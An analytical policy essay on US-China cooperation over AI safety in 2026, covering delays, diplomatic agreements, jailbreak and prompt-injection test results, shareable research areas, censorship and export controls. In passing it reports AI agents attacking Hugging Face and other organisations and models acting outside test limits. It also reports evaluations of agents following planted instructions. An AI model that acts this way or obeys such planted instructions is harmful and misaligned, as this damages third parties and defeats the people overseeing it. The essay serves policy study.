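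*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The estimate comes from a model, not a measurement, but one would expect a small effect when other companies keep working.

The fastest developer determines when dangerous capabilities first appear. Slowing down is therefore close to a weakest-link good, because the leading developer that slows down least limits the total delay. If every leading developer waited six weeks, together they could postpone those capabilities by far more than the sum of the delays each would achieve by waiting alone.

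Waiting has benefits beyond the 2 to 3 days. Anthropic can use the six weeks to make its own model safer, which reduces the total risk even if nobody else waits. A visible delay may also encourage competitors to wait, as players in weakest-link games do better when one of them moves first. But a company with more to lose from waiting may still refuse.

Even a delay by every American company would have a limited effect if Chinese developers carried on. If Moonshot kept up its pace while the American companies made no progress for six weeks, it would close nearly half of its 93-day gap to the best closed models.

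## Safety cooperation between the United States and China

No Chinese developer has joined the American companies' safety agreements, although the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Sharing a safety technique with a Chinese developer means helping a strategic rival as well as a commercial one, so both governments have a large say in whether it happens. In 2026 the two governments began talks on AI safety.

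### What the two governments agreed in 2026

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier contacts between the two countries as limited. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Chinese interest grew after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model capable of hacking, in April 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype, but later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

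Accounts differ on what President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to in Beijing in May. *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (MLex, 2026) reports an agreement on shared guardrails. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes only an agreement to hold new talks on AI safety, with few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. The two governments probably agreed to talk and left the guardrails for later.

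| Date (2026) | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | New talks on AI safety | Agreed in principle, with few details |
| Early September | Developers in both countries "police themselves" and share information | American idea, according to one anonymous source |
| 20 September, New York | Alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security | American proposal |
| 23–25 September, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Agreed and published by both governments |
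| 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Expected by the American side |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Agreed, according to the American side |

The September agreement is one of eight items listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

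The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported a suggestion that developers police themselves to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The suggestion appears in neither text. Six American companies made promises of this kind at the White House four days after the summit, but no Chinese company has signed a matching document.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced a different result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military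 decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a wording that would allow it to act alone in smaller ones.

The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the military agreement or an exchange of testing methods. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

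Both governments have published agreements on the regular dialogue and the incident channel, either of which could carry safety information. The channel is meant for alerts about serious incidents, but Lim and Kok point to the poor record of earlier hotlines. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replied that an alert system requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. Agreeing on contacts and categories of incident would help each side find out quickly whether an attack was deliberate.

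Governments can only share what they know, and private companies would usually learn of an incident first. In July, Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A channel between governments could hardly have identified the source sooner. Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as a missing element, and requiring developers to report incidents to their own government would fill part of this gap.

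### Are Chinese developers the weaker link?

American officials often assume that safety help would flow from careful American companies to careless Chinese ones. Several tests give some support to this.

| Test | Who ran it | Chinese results | American results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests after jailbreaks, January 2025 | Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek R1: 100% | Llama 3.1: 96%; GPT-4o: 86%; o1-preview: 26% |
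| Answering malicious requests after a common jailbreak, September 2025 | US government | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | Comparison models: 8% |
| Overall safety grade, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba: D or D− | Anthropic and OpenAI: C+; Google DeepMind: C; xAI and Meta: D or D− |

The government test comes from *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also tested whether agents would follow instructions planted by an attacker, such as sending fraudulent emails. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. The department also promotes American AI abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. But a biased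 choice of questions could not explain so large a gap. Britain's AI Security Institute also took part in the later study, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, used only 50 harmful requests in *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. The most useful result is that Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, failed almost as often as DeepSeek's model. The developer's priorities seem to matter more than its nationality.

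The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. xAI and Meta did about as badly as the three Chinese companies. The grades depend on public documents and a survey of the companies, so they partly measure how much a company tells outsiders. The institute cautioned in the summer 2025 edition that Chinese companies, which face more national regulation of AI, publish safety policies less often.

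Chinese organisations have written safety frameworks too. Bucknall and colleagues cite voluntary commitments initially signed by 17 companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models against these limits. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Models have since become much better at hacking, so the hacking result is out of date. The framework shows that Chinese researchers look for many of the same dangers as American ones, but it does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

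American companies were responsible for the most serious known accidents of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists the attack on Hugging Face, the compromise of three other organisations by Anthropic's models, and incidents in which Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the limits of safety tests. American companies may disclose more accidents, and they may find more because they look harder. But they also run the most capable agents, which can do the most damage when a company's controls fail.

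Whether the United States or China is the weaker link therefore depends on the danger. A criminal will choose the least protected of the capable models that anyone can download, which is often Chinese. An accident inside a laboratory is likely to do the most harm where the models are most powerful, which for now is the United States. China has as much reason to want better monitoring at OpenAI as the United States has to want better safeguards on Kimi.

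### Four kinds of research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research two rivals could do together without either regretting it. They consider four risks. Joint work could push forward the most advanced AI, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

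| Area | What could leak or go wrong | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems and computing | Details of chips and data-centre security; a hidden way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Very little, if they record what both sides know; one side may bend the standard to its advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Tools that also speed up capability research; details of national systems; planted backdoors | More challenging |
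| Evaluations: tests of what models can and will do | Ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities; knowledge of weapons or networks | More challenging |

Verification scores well because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model, for example, does not teach anyone how to train a better one. Inspectors inside a data centre would still see its hardware and security. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A partner might also build a backdoor into the verification tools so that it falsely appears to comply. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder.

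Protocols are easy to share because they mostly consist of existing knowledge and sharing them doesn't require access to a partner's models. Bucknall and colleagues count as protocols a common definition of an AI incident and rules for what to report and to whom, which the new channel between the two governments lacks. They also suggest standards for protecting model weights, provided that each company keeps its own security arrangements secret. The main danger is political, since countries and companies have often used standards to favour their own products.

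Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. Some tools, such as the Inspect testing framework, which is already public, carry much less risk.

Cooperating on evaluations is difficult because testers try to get a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it is, and anyone who learns their methods can use them to improve a model's performance. For example, asking language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer a score to aim for. Testing for false or biased answers reveals far less, so Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on all evaluations.

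The assessment covers risk and leaves the benefits to later research. The areas of cooperation that leak the least information also do the least to make a particular model safer. For example, a shared definition of an incident would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Verification may be the exception, because it could make other agreements possible, including a joint slowdown. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on what is shared. Agreeing on when to test and what to report would be a protocol, while explaining how to bring out a model's hacking skills would share a risky evaluation method.

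### Obedient models and political censorship

A technique that makes a model follow its developer's rules works whatever the rules are. Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns this requirement into a test. The developer must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of another 500 questions that it should answer.

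Human feedback and refusal training are well suited to getting a model to pass this test, although OpenAI and others developed them for other purposes. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

Better safeguards could make such censorship harder to undo. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove the political restrictions. Such retraining can work when a model has the knowledge and has only learned to withhold it. But filtering the training data can keep knowledge, such as that of biological weapons, out of a model entirely. The same method could keep out the history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, which users would then have to supply themselves.

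The best reply to the concern about censorship is that Chinese developers already have these methods, because American and British researchers published them. Withholding the next safety technique would not give Chinese users freer models, though it could matter if the technique made control much cheaper or more precise. Anyone deciding whether to share a technique can ask whether it detects one particular danger or enforces any rule the operator chooses. A test of whether agents can escape their environment is of little use to a censor, but a monitor that reads everything an agent writes could be set to look for dissent instead of hacking.

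Safety techniques shared with China could also help its military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama to gather and process intelligence. A more reliable model is more useful to an army, and commanders may trust it with more tasks. But everyone has an interest in weapons that do not act without orders. The United States described its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union for this reason. The case for sharing is therefore stronger for techniques that let people stop a system than for techniques that make it better at carrying out a mission.

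### The American lead and what an attacker could learn

Many Americans who worry about AI safety also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales. But he also argues that pacing AI globally will require Chinese cooperation. Chinese officials object to combining such restrictions with cooperation. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

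If the American side is more careful, its lead gives it time to solve safety problems before a less careful developer reaches the same level. Help that speeds up a Chinese developer shortens that time. A technique that made Moonshot 5% faster for a year would cut its 93-day lag by about 18 days. A technique with no capability spillover would not shorten the lag, so the objection applies far more to training methods than to incident reports. The lead is worth protecting only to the extent that American companies use it for safety, and OpenAI left its monitors off while it was at the frontier.

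Chip controls can make safety transfer less risky. A developer short of chips can't speed up much in response to a safer method, as in the example of a rival with a fixed top speed. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. The controls also make diplomacy harder, since loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the UN Security Council that week, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

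Disclosing a defence can also help people get around it. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. If an American company explained how it detects distillation, companies that practise it could use the explanation to avoid detection.

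Whether the United States and China should share a defence depends on whom it is meant to stop. Both want to stop criminals, terrorists and runaway agents, and neither loses much if the other's developers can detect them. A defence that one country uses against the other should stay secret. Many cases fall in between, because a Chinese intelligence agency could study a filter that DeepSeek uses against criminals and learn how to attack an American company that uses a similar one. As with free classifiers, the risk is smaller if each company trains its own version.

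### Checking whether a rival uses the help

A donor that shares a safety technique might never learn whether the recipient used it, just as American scientists could not tell how much China's weapons complex had adopted from the nuclear laboratory exchanges. This problem is smaller with Chinese AI because the leading Chinese developers release many of their models' weights, so anyone can download a model such as Moonshot's Kimi and test how easily it gives dangerous help. American and British government testers did this with Kimi K3, and Moonshot published its own scores for the hacking skills it tried to limit in K3.1 Pro.

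Outsiders cannot check a developer's internal practices by examining a downloaded model. For example, they cannot tell whether the developer monitors its agents during training or stops work after an alert. They also see only the version that the developer chose to release.

Chinese testers have a harder task than American ones because the leading American models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to them in China. Chinese officials therefore have to rely more on American companies' own claims than Americans have to rely on Moonshot's. An agreement that required both sides to prove their models are safe would require a larger increase in openness from the United States than from China, which may be one reason academics have so far done more of the research on verification than governments.

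Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and finally create a global alert system. The United States and China began with alerts, which was probably easier for them because each side can judge a warning for itself and neither has to open its laboratories.

### The cost of keeping safety methods from China

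Withholding a safety technique from Chinese developers does not protect anyone from the models they build without it. Criminals in every country can use these developers' open-weight models, and if one is used to attack an American hospital, it does not help the hospital that Anthropic's models would have refused to assist. The same applies in reverse to a Chinese hospital attacked by AI agents from an American laboratory.

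Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in DigiChina's forum that Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. Models like Mythos can find flaws in software that both countries use, so leaving China out could leave a large part of the world's networks unrepaired. The obvious objection is that Chinese spies would also use the model to find flaws. American companies could share the repairs but not the model, though skilled attackers could work out from each repair where the flaw was, as they already can from every public software update.

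Dialogue also benefits the side that has more to teach. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that the United States learns through dialogue where Chinese AI is going and what has failed there. Joint research already provides some of this knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American researchers have written AI safety papers with Chinese co-authors more often than with co-authors from any other foreign country, though most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

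Withholding a safety technique makes the most sense when it has a large spillover, the rival could not soon develop it alone, and the donor can keep it secret. Few safety methods meet all three conditions. Most leading methods have come from published research, and employees take what they know with them when they change companies.

### What export controls allow

American controls on AI mainly restrict chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Bessent, Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few.

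Public knowledge is much easier to export. The American export regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has published or basic research intended for publication, so an American company can put a safety method online for Chinese developers to read. But explaining an unpublished method to a Chinese engineer counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California, and whether it requires a licence depends on the technology, the recipient and the use. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to give a listed company any technology that the regulations cover, which can include unpublished advice on safety.

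China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

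Both countries' rules thus barely restrict published safety research. Moonshot could publish a paper on its data filtering, and OpenAI could publish one on its monitors. The rules are least helpful for information that developers should not publish, such as a new jailbreak that works on both American and Chinese models. Publishing it would inform attackers, but sending it privately to a Chinese company might require a licence that would arrive long after the warning stopped being useful. The two governments could grant standing permission for such warnings, or let companies send them through the new incident channel.
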